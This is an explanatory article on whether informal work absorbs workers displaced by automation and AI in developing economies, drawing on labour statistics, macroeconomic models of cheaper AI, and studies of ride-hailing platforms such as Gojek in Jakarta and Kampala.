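# Informal employment as a buffer against automation, and what digital platforms may do to it

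## What informal work is and why displaced workers may turn to it

Informal employment is work without social insurance or legal protection. Some informal workers are employees whose employers have not registered them, and others run unregistered small businesses such as market stalls, repair shops and motorcycle taxis. In many developing economies, informal workers outnumber formal ones. Many economists think informal work also acts as a buffer, because people who lose a formal job or never find one can turn to it, so unemployment rises less than it otherwise would.

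Economists say automation displaces formal workers when a machine or program does their tasks. Informal work may absorb these workers as it has absorbed others. But ride-hailing apps, delivery apps and other digital platforms are changing informal work, and it may not keep taking people in as before.

### Who counts as informal

The current statistical definition dates from 2023 and comes from the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets standards under the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. According to WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for informal workers, a job is informal if formal arrangements such as labour law, income tax and social security do not cover it "in law or in practice". A worker with a legal right to sick pay may therefore still hold an informal job if the employer never pays the contributions.

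The informal sector is narrower than informal employment. It consists of unregistered businesses, which have no legal existence apart from their owners and keep no complete accounts for the tax office. Informal employment includes the people who work in these businesses, as well as undeclared workers in registered firms and private households.

If a registered garment factory pays a worker in cash and keeps her off the payroll, she is in informal employment but outside the informal sector, because the factory is a formal business. If she did the same work in an unregistered workshop, she would be in both.

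An independent worker's job is formal or informal depending on the status of their business. If a street vendor works alone at an unregistered stall, for example, the stall belongs to the informal sector and the vendor's job is informal.

App drivers are hard to classify. In 2018 the statisticians created a category, the dependent contractor, for people who work for profit but do not control how the work is organised and have no direct access to customers. WIEGO's examples include homeworkers, contract farmers and workers who get their tasks through a digital labour platform. A driver of this kind has a formal job only if he has formal status himself, for instance as a registered taxpayer, and if formal arrangements effectively cover his work. The platform company's registration is not enough to make his job formal. In many countries nearly all dependent contractors hold informal jobs, according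 to the ILO analysis reported in People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment*. Statistical offices are still adopting the 2018 categories, so a survey may well list the driver as simply self-employed.

Academic studies often use a rougher test. *The impact of robots in Latin America* (Brambilla, César and colleagues, 2023) defines the informality rate as the share of salaried workers who do not pay into a pension fund and have no right to a contributory pension. This rate excludes the self-employed. Two informality rates for the same country can therefore differ widely and both be correct.

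### How many people work informally

The ILO projects that about 2.1 billion people will work informally in 2026 (Lennon, 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*). In 2025, 57.9% of all workers were informal, slightly more than the 57.4% in 2015 (UN Statistics Division, 2026, *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*). The rate had been declining slowly until 2019 and has barely changed since. It varies greatly by region.

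| Region | Share of workers in informal employment, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 87.6% |
| Southern Asia | 85.6% |
| Northern Africa | 62.7% |
| Eastern and South-eastern Asia | 53.9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 51.2% |
| Central Asia | 40.4% |
| Western Asia | 38.5% |
| Northern America and Europe | 8.1% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 1.4% |

Income explains much of the difference in informal employment rates between countries. Macao News' *Global employment outlook marred by stalled progress and looming risks* gives ILO rates of 90.2% in low-income countries, 83.4% in lower-middle-income countries and 53% in upper-middle-income ones. Rates also vary widely within regions. In Latin America, MercoPress (2025) reports rates of around 25% in Chile and Uruguay, close to 70% in Peru and Ecuador, and above 80% in Bolivia.

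These differences affect the role informal work can play as a buffer. In Brazil or Mexico, millions of people hold formal jobs that might be automated. Where nine in ten workers are already informal, there are few such jobs to lose, and automation would harm workers mostly by preventing formal jobs from being created.

### Why the unemployment rate is a poor gauge

Labour force surveys count people as unemployed only if they have no work, want it and are looking for it. Someone who did even one hour of paid work in the survey week normally counts as employed. So a machinist who loses her job on Friday and is selling phone cases by Monday may never be counted as unemployed.

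Unemployed workers also need money for food and rent. In countries with high poverty, most cannot afford to stay unemployed, as UN DESA (2025), the UN's economic and social affairs department, points out. The ILO calculates that only 16.7% of the world's unemployed receive unemployment benefits, with coverage of 56.1% in high-income countries, 2.5% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.2% in low-income countries. The global figure rose by only 1.3 percentage points between 2015 and 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division.

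The design of the schemes explains part of this. Workers must prove that they have lost a job to claim, which usually restricts cover to people with formal wage contracts, as Gerard, Gonzaga and Naritomi explain in *Job Displacement Insurance in Developing Countries*. None of the low-income countries among the 163 countries in their data has unemployment insurance. Most governments instead require employers to make a single severance payment at dismissal. Developing countries with unemployment insurance tend to require a longer record of contributions than developed countries and to stop paying sooner, although the benefit replaces a similar share of the lost wage.

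Mexico's unemployment rate of 2.8% is among the lowest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, yet The Rio Times reports that 55% of Mexican workers were informal at the end of 2025. Low unemployment there can coexist with a shortage of formal jobs.

Survey data from middle-income countries, reviewed by Gerard and colleagues, show that many people who lose a formal job move into self-employment or undeclared wage work, while many others remain unemployed. People can also combine unemployment benefits with informal work. In Brazil, the government cannot distinguish claimants who are idle from those who work off the books. Brazilian benefits delay people's return to formal jobs, and one estimate by Britto, cited by Gerard and colleagues, attributes 57% of that delay to extra informal work.

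### A queue or a choice

Why people work informally in the first place is an old dispute, and it bears directly on what a displaced worker can expect.

The older answer is that informal workers are queuing for scarce formal jobs. W. Arthur Lewis, writing in 1954, divided a poor economy into a small modern sector and a large traditional one, full of people whose work adds very little to output: porters, petty traders, surplus hands on the family farm. Modern firms can draw on this reserve for a long time without raising wages much. John Harris and Michael Todaro put the waiting into a model in 1970. In their account a minimum wage holds urban formal pay above the level at which every applicant would find a job. Migrants keep coming to the city until the income they can expect there equals what they would earn at home. Later versions add informal earnings, and the condition becomes:

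*p* × *formal wage* + (1 − *p*) × *informal earnings* = *rural income*

Here *p* is the chance of holding a formal job. Suppose the formal wage is 200 and rural income is 100. If people without a formal job earn nothing, migration stops once the formal share of the urban workforce has fallen to half. If they can earn 50 informally, more people are willing to wait for a formal job, and migration continues until the formal share has fallen to a third.

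On this account, a displaced worker waits for another formal job and lives on whatever she can earn from informal work in the meantime. The OECD describes former formal employees and business owners doing roughly this where formal jobs were unavailable.

William Maloney, an economist at the World Bank, disputed this view from the late 1990s, drawing largely on Mexican surveys. He found that workers moved in both directions between formal and informal jobs, and that many of the self-employed had chosen to leave formal employment for independence or better money. Formal benefits may be worth little to workers who already have health cover through a spouse or doubt that their pension will ever be paid, so moving into informal work need not leave them worse off.

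Recent research suggests that whether people choose informal work depends on the group. *Learning in the Shadows* (Guo and Lagos Mondragon, 2025) finds that a large share of Brazil's high-income entrepreneurs operate informally and that they are more likely than others to formalise later, which suggests that they chose informality. Informal employees probably did not, since they would give up a substantial part of their earnings for a formal job. *Informality*, a review by Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025), reports an estimate by Finamor that the average informal employee would give up 18.7% of earnings to have the same job made formal. About 62% of that value comes from greater stability and better prospects in later job searches, and the rest from the insurance that formal jobs carry. A comparable estimate for Mexico puts the value of a formal job at 14% to 20% of the median monthly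 wage.

### Why small firms stay informal

*Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea, 2018) examines informality from the side of firms rather than workers. A firm decides whether to register and, if it does, whether to hire some workers off the books. Registration brings taxes and paperwork but also better access to credit. Staying unregistered avoids the taxes but risks getting caught, and that risk grows with size because inspectors notice large businesses more easily. Small, unproductive firms therefore gain by staying unregistered, while productive firms that want to expand eventually find it too risky. The risk of hiring off the books also grows with size, which is why large firms have a higher share of formal workers.

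Ulyssea used Brazilian data to estimate how many informal firms fit each of three common descriptions. Of these firms, 9.3% are potentially productive but stay informal because of the cost of registering. Another 41.9% could survive as formal firms but earn more by avoiding taxes and rules. The remaining 48.8% are too unproductive to survive formally and exist because their owners need an income.

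Field evidence fits this breakdown fairly well. In an experiment by De Mel and colleagues that the 2025 review describes, removing registration costs had no effect on its own, but adding a payment worth two months' profit for the median firm produced a formalisation effect of 47%.

The last and largest group probably matters most for displaced workers. A person with few savings can start such a business quickly because it requires so little, but for the same reason it is unlikely to pay well.

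### What automation does to the demand for labour

Automation does more than eliminate jobs. A bottling plant that installs packing robots can illustrate the three effects that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish in *Automation and New Tasks*.

Under the displacement effect, robots pack the bottles and the plant needs fewer packers. The productivity effect raises demand for labour. Lower costs allow the plant to cut prices and sell more, so it needs more people for tasks that robots do not do, such as driving and sales. Lower prices also leave customers with money to spend elsewhere. Automation may bring new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as maintaining and programming the robots, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Total demand for labour rises or falls depending on whether the productivity and reinstatement effects outweigh displacement. Acemoglu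 and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

In an economy with much informal work, displacement is likely to begin in formal jobs. Brambilla and colleagues argue that large firms are more productive and better able to finance robots, and that formal workers are concentrated in them. The other effects may create formal jobs, but not necessarily for the people displaced. VoxDev's *How does cheap access to foreign technology impact the informal sector?* (2026) summarises a study by Bas and Bombarda of Mexican manufacturing between 1993 and 2001, when tariffs on imported inputs fell sharply. A typical cut of 12 percentage points raised a worker's probability of formal employment by 3.5 points, and by 4.6 points for those with more than 14 years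 of education. Imported inputs are only loosely comparable to robots, but the case shows that new technology can move workers out of informal jobs as well as into them, and that the better educated may gain most.

### The two views

According to the first view, automation mainly removes formal jobs, and most people who lose them cannot afford to wait for another formal job, so they take up informal work. Unemployment then stays low, although many displaced workers may earn less and lose their social insurance.

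Digital platforms are online services that match buyers with workers or sellers and usually set the terms. According to the competing view, they will take over, shrink or automate much of this informal work. People who lose formal jobs would then be unable to turn to it, or could do so only on a platform company's terms.

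## The case that informal work absorbs displaced workers

The buffer view depends on informal work being easy to enter, so that a clerk whose employer replaces her with software can soon sell cooked food from her doorstep.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) builds this idea into a model of a typical Latin American economy where half of all work is informal. In the model, households and firms make choices each quarter, and wages and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Central banks often use models of this type, and economists had already used them to show informal work cushioning recessions. The 2026 model adds AI, which firms buy from abroad at a world market price, and traces how a fall in that price affects formal and informal jobs.

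### How workers move between formal and informal jobs

Formal firms in the model make goods that they can sell abroad. They use capital such as machinery, formal labour and imported AI. Labour and AI together form a bundle, Z, which firms combine with capital, K:

Y_f = A_f · K^0.4 · Z^0.6

Y_f is formal output and A_f is the productivity of formal firms. With these exponents, firms spend 40% of their revenue on capital and 60% on the bundle, whatever the prices. Cheaper AI can change the split between AI and workers within that 60%, and it can change firms' total revenue.

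Informal businesses use only labour:

Y = A · L^γ

Here Y is informal output, A is informal productivity and L is the hours people work informally. The exponent γ is 0.65, so doubling the hours raises output by only 57%. Informal businesses also sell only domestically, so their income depends on what local households spend on meals, haircuts and repairs.

Workers move freely between the two sectors and go wherever an extra hour pays more. They stop moving when

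W = p · γ · A · L^(γ−1)

W is the formal wage and p is the price of informal goods relative to formal ones. The right-hand side is the value of what one more hour of informal work produces. If formal firms need fewer people and offer a lower wage, informal work pays slightly better than formal work, so people move into it. As informal labor, L, grows, each extra hour produces less, and the return to informal work falls until it equals the formal wage again.

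This mobility condition expresses the buffer mathematically. The closer γ is to 1, the less output per hour would fall as informal businesses took in more people. If γ were low, even a small inflow would reduce output per hour sharply.

### When cheaper AI costs formal jobs

Whether formal firms need fewer people depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other when their relative prices change. If the price of AI falls by 1% relative to wages, firms use 1.5% more AI per worker at an elasticity of 1.5, and 0.8% more at an elasticity of 0.8.

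Suppose a call centre spends 10 on AI and 90 on staff, and the price of AI halves while wages and the total budget stay the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, it buys so much more AI that its AI spending rises to 13.6, leaving 86.4 for staff, so it employs 4% fewer people. With an elasticity of 0.8, it buys more AI but spends only about 8.8 on it, leaving 91.2 for staff, so it employs slightly more people. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the split does not change.

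But cheaper AI also changes the firm's budget. It lowers costs, so the firm produces and earns more, and invests in more machinery, which makes its workers more productive. When Montes-Rojas and colleagues let all markets adjust, formal employment falls only when the elasticity exceeds about 1.35. Between 1 and 1.35, AI replaces workers in some tasks, but formal firms still employ more people overall.

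Nobody has estimated this elasticity directly for AI in Latin America. The economists chose 0.8 and 1.5 from a range they inferred from measures of occupations' exposure to AI. They cite Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for conventional machinery in US manufacturing. If the elasticity for AI were that low, the model would predict more formal jobs and no displaced workers for informal work to absorb.

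Recent evidence from developing countries is broadly consistent with this view, though it does not measure the elasticity. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation and could make 16.2% meaningfully more productive. The Bank's *World Development Report 2026* also finds that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI.

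### What happens when AI gets 1% cheaper

The main simulation lowers the world price of AI by 1% and follows the economy for 20 quarters as the price gradually moves back towards its old level. About half of the fall is reversed after seven quarters. The table gives the total change over the five years.

| Outcome | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
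| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

Each figure is the sum of the quarterly deviations from the normal level, multiplied by 1,000, and is not a percentage. The figures' signs and relative sizes therefore matter more than the numbers themselves. The ranges come from varying γ between 0.55 and 0.75.

At an elasticity of 1.5, formal employment falls and informal employment rises, as the buffer view predicts. But informal work gains five or six times as many hours as formal work loses, so displaced formal workers can account for at most a fifth of the increase. The rest comes from people choosing to work longer because pay has risen.

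Informal employment grows even at an elasticity of 0.8, when AI displaces nobody, and it grows more than when AI displaces workers. As their incomes rise, households buy more informal goods and services, so informal businesses need more labour. Since formal and informal work each start with half of all hours, the informal share also rises slightly. A rise in informal employment after firms adopt AI is therefore weak evidence that AI has pushed people out of formal jobs.

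The size of this demand effect depends on how willing households are to replace informal goods with formal ones. In the main simulation, the elasticity between the two is 0.95, so households divide their spending in nearly fixed proportions. In another version it is 0.44, so families who buy more formal goods also want more restaurant meals and repairs. Informal businesses then raise wages to meet this demand and draw workers out of formal jobs, so formal employment falls at once even when AI complements labour. With an elasticity of 1.5, households switch readily to cheaper formal products, and formal jobs decline only if AI is a much closer substitute for labour, with an elasticity between the two of about 1.88.

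Montes-Rojas and colleagues check the substitution case against ranges they derive from de Souza's 2025 study of software and local labour markets in Latin America. The simulated changes in informal employment and wages fall within those ranges, but the simulated loss of formal jobs is below the range of 0.2 to 0.5, on the same scale as the table. The comparison is rough because de Souza's estimates are for local areas and the model covers a whole economy.

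### Why pay rises even when formal jobs shrink

In the simulation, wages rise even as people lose formal jobs and more of them compete for informal work. Cheaper AI reduces formal firms' costs, so they produce more and national income rises. Households spend part of the extra income on informal goods. Informal businesses struggle to expand output, so the price of those goods, p in the mobility condition, goes up. The higher price makes an hour of informal work worth more, and formal employers have to match that pay.

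External debt also falls slightly, because formal firms produce more goods to sell abroad. Lenders then charge the country less interest, firms invest in more capital, and formal workers become more productive over the following years. This restores some of the formal jobs that AI initially removed.

The rise in wages has a more general cause. Competition keeps the price of formal goods equal to the cost of making them. In the model's long run, the interest rate is fixed, and so is the cost of capital. If AI gets cheaper, costs drop below the price, and firms compete for workers until higher wages bring costs back up to the price. If AI accounts for 10% of what firms spend on the bundle and labour for 90%, a permanent 1% fall in the price of AI must raise wages by about 0.11%. This holds whether AI replaces workers or complements them.

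Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove a broader version of the result. They assume a constant interest rate, perfect competition and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). Under these assumptions, new technology raises the average wage as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. If workers can also choose their occupations freely, every group of workers gains.

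The formal sector in the 2026 model meets these conditions in the long run, so the wage increase comes more from the assumptions than from anything particular about AI. Caselli and Manning also note that wages may fall if technology raises interest rates or lets firms charge higher mark-ups, or if the gains go to the owners of a scarce input, such as a rare earth needed to build robots. Their proof compares an economy before and after the change, so it leaves out what workers go through in between. Acemoglu and Restrepo found lower wages in US districts that adopted more robots, although such local comparisons miss gains that spread across the whole country.

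The wage in the table also overstates what workers gain, because the model measures it in formal goods, and households also buy informal goods, which have become more expensive. Workers still gain, because total hours rise, and in this model that happens only if pay has risen faster than consumer prices.

### What crowding does to informal earnings

Without the growth in demand, an inflow of displaced workers would reduce informal earnings considerably. Part of the loss would come from diminishing returns alone. Under the mobility condition, if informal employment grows by 10% and prices do not change, the return to informal labour is multiplied by 1.10^(0.65−1), or 0.967, a fall of about 3.3%.

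But 10% more labour also produces about 6.4% more informal goods, and customers will buy the extra only if it is cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between formal and informal goods is 0.95 and households consume as many formal goods as before, the price of informal goods falls by about 6.3%. Together, the two effects reduce the return to informal labour by about 9.4%.

Informal businesses as a group now sell 6.4% more at prices 6.3% lower, so their total income hardly changes. In effect, 110 people share what 100 earned before. Crowding is this fall in earnings when more people share the same demand for informal goods and services. The development economists Lukas Schlogl and Andy Sumner likewise expect automation in poorer countries to bring stagnant wages rather than mass unemployment.

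The loss depends heavily on how easily customers switch from formal goods to informal ones. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

| Elasticity between formal and informal goods | Fall in the return to informal labour |
|---|---|
| 0.44 | 16.0% |
| 0.95 | 9.4% |
| 1.5 | 7.2% |
| 8 | 4.0% |
| Prices fixed | 3.3% |

Informal traders can take in many newcomers without much loss of pay if they can win customers from supermarkets and formal repair shops. If they can sell only to people who already buy from them, newcomers mostly take business from existing traders. The value of γ hardly matters by comparison. With an elasticity of 0.95, pay falls by between 9.3% and 9.4% whether γ is 0.55 or 0.75.

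For informal pay to hold steady in the 10% example, households would have to consume about 9.8% more formal goods, because spending on informal goods rises with formal consumption. In the main simulation, displacement is so small that cheaper AI can supply the extra consumption needed. It might not if many formal workers lost their jobs at once. We can't tell from the published results, because the economists solve the model with a linear approximation, which is most reliable for small changes.

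In another of their simulations, demand does not grow in this way. Firms shift towards AI even though it has not become cheaper, for instance because managers favour automation. When AI substitutes for labour, formal employment falls and formal output declines for a time. Households then have less to spend, so informal businesses sell less, and informal employment and the wage also fall. Informal work therefore does not absorb the displaced workers, even though they can enter it freely. The losses are smaller when AI complements labour.

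### The models behind it

The 2026 model builds on research about recessions. In *Informal Employment and Business Cycles in Emerging Economies*, Fernández and Meza (2015) studied Mexico between 1987 and 2010 using five measures of informal employment. All five tended to rise when output was weak and fall when it was strong, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.50. Partly for this reason, total employment fluctuated only 0.42 times as much as output, compared with 0.74 times in Canada.

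In Fernández and Meza's model, a shock to the productivity of formal firms reaches informal producers only in part, with about 64% passing through immediately. A bad year therefore hurts formal work more, and people move into self-employment. Fernández and Meza chose the 64% so that the model would reproduce the observed correlation, so the match is not independent evidence for the buffer. The model's timing is better evidence, because it also reproduces the delay before informal employment responds to a downturn, which they had not set it to match.

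They assumed that households switch very easily between formal and informal goods, with an elasticity of 8. When they lowered it to 2 and left the other settings alone, informal employment rose and fell with output and no longer acted as a buffer. They restored the original pattern by weakening the link between formal and informal productivity. The 2026 model uses an even lower elasticity, 0.95, which helps to explain why informal work expands there even when formal firms are hiring.

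Neither of these models includes unemployment. Fernández and Meza left it out for simplicity and because Mexico's unemployment rate averaged only 3.4% between 1987 and 2003. Horvath and Yang (2022) add it in *Unemployment dynamics and informality in small open economies*. In their model, formal employers must advertise vacancies and workers must search for them, and formal and informal jobs pay different wages. A person without a formal job may work informally or not work at all.

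In their data from 14 advanced and 14 emerging economies, the unemployment rate fluctuated 7.74 times as much as output in the advanced group and 4.63 times as much in the emerging group, where the informal economy was almost twice as large. In their model, this ratio also falls, from 5.82 to 2.78, as the informal share of employment rises from 10% to 50%. Formal firms draw more of their new workers from informal jobs and fewer from unemployment, so the unemployment rate moves less. However, formal employment and output fluctuate more.

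This supports the buffer view better, because people in the model can be unemployed, and the unemployment rate swings less relative to output when informal work is common. It does not show that informal work lowers unemployment, since Horvath and Yang keep the long-run rate the same throughout. Anyone in their model who wants an informal job can also still get one immediately. Lizarazo and Tan (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Informality and Shock Propagation in an Open Economy*. In their model, formal wages and prices adjust slowly while informal ones adjust freely, which gives the economy a flexible way to respond to shocks.

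### How much of the absorption comes from the assumptions

In the model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, total hours of work are formal hours plus informal hours. People who leave formal work can work informally or choose to work less, but they cannot look for a job and fail to find one. Low unemployment is therefore an assumption of the model, and its results concern how many hours people work, in which sector and for what pay.

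Free movement is a strong assumption too. A dismissed bank clerk may have no tools, customers or place to sell, and established vendors may keep her off the best corners. Fernández and Meza call their version of the assumption "probably extreme". They defend it by citing how often Mexican workers move between formal and informal jobs, and research that finds no sharp divide between the two markets. But frequent moves in normal times do not show that informal work could absorb many people who lose their jobs at once.

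In the model, formal and informal work pay the same hourly wage, so moving to informal work can't lower a displaced worker's hourly pay, the loss such workers may fear most. The model also leaves out social insurance, so nobody loses it by moving. Finamor's estimate of how much pay informal employees would give up for a formal job suggests that formal and informal jobs are far from equal in value.

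The model also has only one household, which supplies both kinds of labour and pools all income, including profits. That household gains the equivalent of 0.04% of its consumption when AI substitutes for labour and 0.52% when AI complements it. Montes-Rojas and colleagues point out that these averages cannot show who gains and who loses. An average gain of 0.04% could easily include large losses for displaced clerks and gains for the owners of the firms that replaced them.

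*Labor Informality and Macroeconomic Volatility* (Ávila-Montealegre, Grajales-Olarte and colleagues, 2026) models Colombia with two groups of households. High-skilled households always work formally and can save and borrow. Low-skilled households divide their time between formal and informal jobs and spend whatever they earn, because they have no access to credit. Formal wages adjust slowly, so after a shock firms change the number of people they employ. Informal work may steady employment in this setting, but low-skilled households' consumption still rises and falls with their income.

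Data from 60 countries between 1990 and 2020 fit this account. Where the informal economy is larger, consumption fluctuates more relative to output, with a correlation of 0.36. Relative consumption volatility is 25% higher in Peru, where the informal economy is 53% of GDP, than in Indonesia, where it is 18%. The Colombian model explains about 36% of the link between informality and volatile consumption. A country can thus have steady employment while many of its workers have unstable living standards.

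Montes-Rojas and colleagues assume that only formal firms use AI. They also simulate a rise in informal productivity, citing the spread of digital payments among unregistered businesses as a possible cause. In this simulation, informal output grows and people work more hours in both sectors, but informal prices drop so far that the wage, measured in formal goods, falls. The lower prices pass much of the benefit to customers. The model does not cover technology that takes over informal workers' own tasks, or a company that comes between them and their customers and charges for access.

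## The case that platforms will take over or shrink informal work

In Montes-Rojas and colleagues' model, informal workers sell directly to households and keep what they earn. Many real informal workers now find customers through companies such as Gojek and Grab, which run ride-hailing apps in Indonesia. The company assigns their customers, sets their prices, and takes part of each payment.

There is no standard statement of the view that platforms will weaken the buffer by taking over or shrinking informal work. Researchers have argued parts of it, but most of them study how platforms treat workers rather than what happens to people who have just lost formal jobs. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) expects AI to displace mainly formal workers, who may then need informal work (*Lessons from online gig work in India and Indonesia*, 2025). That leaves open whether informal work can still absorb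 them and who would set the terms.

The view combines two claims. One is that companies will take over informal work, and people will keep doing it but lose control over it and part of their income. The other is that informal work will shrink, so fewer people will be able to make a living from it.

The takeover claim has more support among researchers. In *Cannibalizing the Informal Economy*, Meagher (2018) examined cheap products and services that companies design for poor customers, using the mobile-money service M-Pesa and micro-insurance as cases. She argues that companies copy informal business methods, use informal networks without paying for them, bypass the points where informal operators make their profits, and shift risk onto those operators. The operators stay in business but lose profits and control. Researchers at the London School of Economics reached a milder conclusion in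 a white paper reported by Quartz. They warned of digital innovations "bypassing and disadvantaging some precarious workers even as they include others".

Pension Policy International's *India's Informal Sector and AI* argues that AI disproportionately affects retail, logistics, transport and routine services, where India's informal workers are concentrated. This argument comes closer to the claim that informal work will shrink, but studies of Latin America find formal workers more exposed to AI than informal ones.

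Platforms could affect informal work through three channels: they can replace the middleman, draw customers away from workers outside the platform, and automate tasks.

### Replacing the middleman

Informal workers often find work through a labour broker, a dispatcher, a wholesaler or a relative. An essay in Bot Populi describes how platforms for domestic work, deliveries, repairs and transport assign jobs by software, replacing both brokers and workers' own contacts. This is called disintermediation, although the platform company usually becomes the new middleman. Other middlemen may also appear, as the Oxford Internet Institute found that some online contractors take jobs from a platform and offer them on it again at a lower rate.

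According to the essay, contacts are one of the few assets poor workers have. When a cleaner with regular clients is ill, she can reschedule or send a friend in her place, but a platform's software may only record a cancellation.

Platforms could, however, help a displaced worker such as a dismissed clerk, who has no regular clients and may not know a broker. Athreya (2020), in *Slaves to Technology*, found that migrants in South Africa were more likely than local workers to look for domestic work online because they lacked local workers' contacts. Replacing personal networks can therefore help newcomers while taking an advantage away from established workers.

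The old middlemen were not always better either. In Athreya's earlier research on young women moving to cities for work, many felt compelled to use brokers and ended up in debt bondage to them. The brokers controlled the women by controlling what the women knew about the jobs. Platforms could have fixed this by giving workers more information, but ride-hailing drivers told Athreya that they had to accept trips without seeing the fare or destination.

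### Drawing customers away from other workers

A platform can also affect informal workers who never join it. Managers of ride-hailing companies in Kampala told Mallett that they had set their prices to undercut motorcycle taxis outside the apps (*The plat-formalisation fallacy*, 2025).

Suppose 100 motorcycle-taxi riders carry 1,000 passengers a day, or ten each. Half of them join an app with lower fares, and the total rises to 1,200 passengers. If 800 of these book through the app, its riders carry 16 passengers each and the others carry only eight. Riders outside the app have lost 20% of their customers, even though the trade has grown by 20%. They would have lost none if all 300 passengers gained by the app's riders had been new to motorcycle taxis.

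Riders outside the app can join too, but then more riders share its passengers. The IMF's *Rethinking the World of Work* (2020) warns that low barriers to entry on platforms can lead to an oversupply of workers. The same crowding lowers earnings in any informal trade, but a platform can draw workers from a whole city rather than one neighbourhood.

### Automating allocation, pricing and supervision

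In algorithmic management, software does a manager's work of assigning tasks, setting pay and evaluating workers. Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* describes its use in taxi and delivery work. On a ride-hailing app, the software tracks where drivers are and which trips they accept, matches each passenger with a driver and calculates the fare. After the trip, it updates the driver's performance record, which can affect the trips they get next.

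Stands and small delivery firms need people to do some of this work, and those jobs may disappear. Companies can also test new methods on informal workers with little interference from regulators. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes this about ride-hailing, food delivery and logistics in India.

Such software also affects who can stay in the trade. SOAS's *Precarity on two wheels* reports that allocation schemes in Indonesia give fewer orders to less productive drivers, who often quit and tend to return to other informal work. The platform then displaces workers rather than absorbing them, which adds to the crowding in other informal jobs.

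AI can also replace an informal service outright. The World Bank suggests that AI may be taking over from cybercafé workers and local brokers who help people deal with government procedures. People who can use a chatbot to fill in a form don't need to pay a broker to do it. Driverless vehicles would have a similar effect in transport, because companies would no longer need drivers.

### A motorcycle taxi ride before and after Gojek

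Jakarta's motorcycle taxis, called *ojek*, show what changes in a single transaction. Nowak (2022), in *Provincializing Platform Capitalism*, spent twelve months studying the trade.

Before the apps, a passenger leaving a train station walked to a nearby stand and haggled over the fare with the driver at the front of the queue. Drivers had regular customers, and serving another driver's regular was a serious offence. Some stands charged poorer residents less. Nothing was in writing, and a driver could refuse a trip without penalty.

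Gojek started as a call centre in 2010 and launched its app in 2015. Now the passenger enters a destination, the software assigns a driver, and the app shows a price. The driver can still refuse the trip, but UNSW BusinessThink's *How Gojek brought order to Indonesia's informal economy* reports that refusals count against his performance record. The table compares the two arrangements. Its last column describes ride-hailing apps in general, because commissions and rules differ between companies.

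| | At the stand | Through an app |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the customer? | The driver, through the queue or his regulars | The company's matching software |
| Who sets the fare? | Driver and passenger, by haggling | The company's pricing software |
| Who holds the driver's reputation? | Regular passengers and other drivers | The company, in its ratings and records |
| Who keeps the margin? | The driver, though some stands pay local strongmen | The driver, after the company's commission |
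| Who decides who may drive? | The stand's members, sometimes with the strongmen | The company |

*When digital platforms enter informal sectors*, by Faik, Gwee and colleagues, describes the same shift more generally, drawing on interviews with Gojek's executives, drivers and customers. It concludes that Gojek wrote the market's rules into its software, standardised how drivers work, and controlled who belonged to its network. Background checks and green uniforms separated its drivers from everyone else.

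The stands had also controlled who could join. After the financial crisis of the late 1990s, many laid-off workers spent their severance pay on a motorbike and became *ojek* drivers, a transport historian told Nowak. Informal work acted as a buffer for them, but later entrants often had to pay a fee. Stands limited their numbers and charged new members between $50 and $1,000, depending on how busy the location was. Retiring drivers could pass their permits on to relatives. Many stands therefore lacked the free entry that the buffer model assumes, even before any app arrived.

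Gojek and Grab broke this system partly by recruiting its members. They paid bonuses to drivers who signed up others, used investors' money to raise drivers' pay, and waived some of their requirements. One early Gojek driver told Nowak that a strongman's coordinator hit him when he came to recruit at a stand in Central Jakarta. The driver phoned his office and asked for fifty places. Forty men came, and Gojek accepted them all, even though some had expired vehicle registrations.

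Each new member of a stand takes passengers from the others, so members gain by keeping people out. But a platform that earns a share of every trip gains from having more drivers, because passengers wait less and book more often. Gojek had an estimated 3.1 million drivers by 2023. A growing platform may therefore admit more displaced workers than the stands did, although each may earn less.

A platform's openness to new drivers depends on the company's interests. Gojek normally requires drivers to be literate and to have a smartphone, a licence and a valid vehicle registration. A company with plenty of drivers can enforce such rules strictly or stop accepting applicants, and displaced workers then have to look elsewhere.

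### What a commission does to the buffer

The mobility condition in the buffer model, which sets the formal wage equal to the return to another hour of informal work, can illustrate the effect of a commission. If a platform takes a share t of each payment, the condition becomes:

W = (1−t) · p · γ · A · L^(γ−1)

As before, p is the price of informal services, A is productivity and L is informal labour. The commission is an illustrative addition to the model of Montes-Rojas and colleagues. Adding it this way assumes that all informal work goes through a platform.

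With a commission of 20%, workers keep 80% of the price. Their return stays the same only if p × A rises by 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A platform can raise A by cutting the time drivers spend waiting, and it can support p by bringing in new customers.

Higher productivity alone may not be enough, because more trips can push down the fare. If productivity (A) rises by 25% while the number of workers and households' consumption of formal goods stay the same, the price falls so much that workers' return drops by about 21%. This uses the model's elasticity of 0.95 between formal and informal goods. At an elasticity of 8, customers switch readily from formal services, and the return drops by only 3%. Workers therefore gain much more from a platform that attracts people who used to take formal taxis than from one that moves existing passengers faster.

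Mallett reports that many platforms in Kampala started with little or no commission, but that rates gradually rose, in some cases to 20%. In his survey, app riders grossed 12% more per week than other riders but typically netted less. A commission of about 10.7% cancels a 12% gain, even before a rider pays for the phone and helmets that some companies require.

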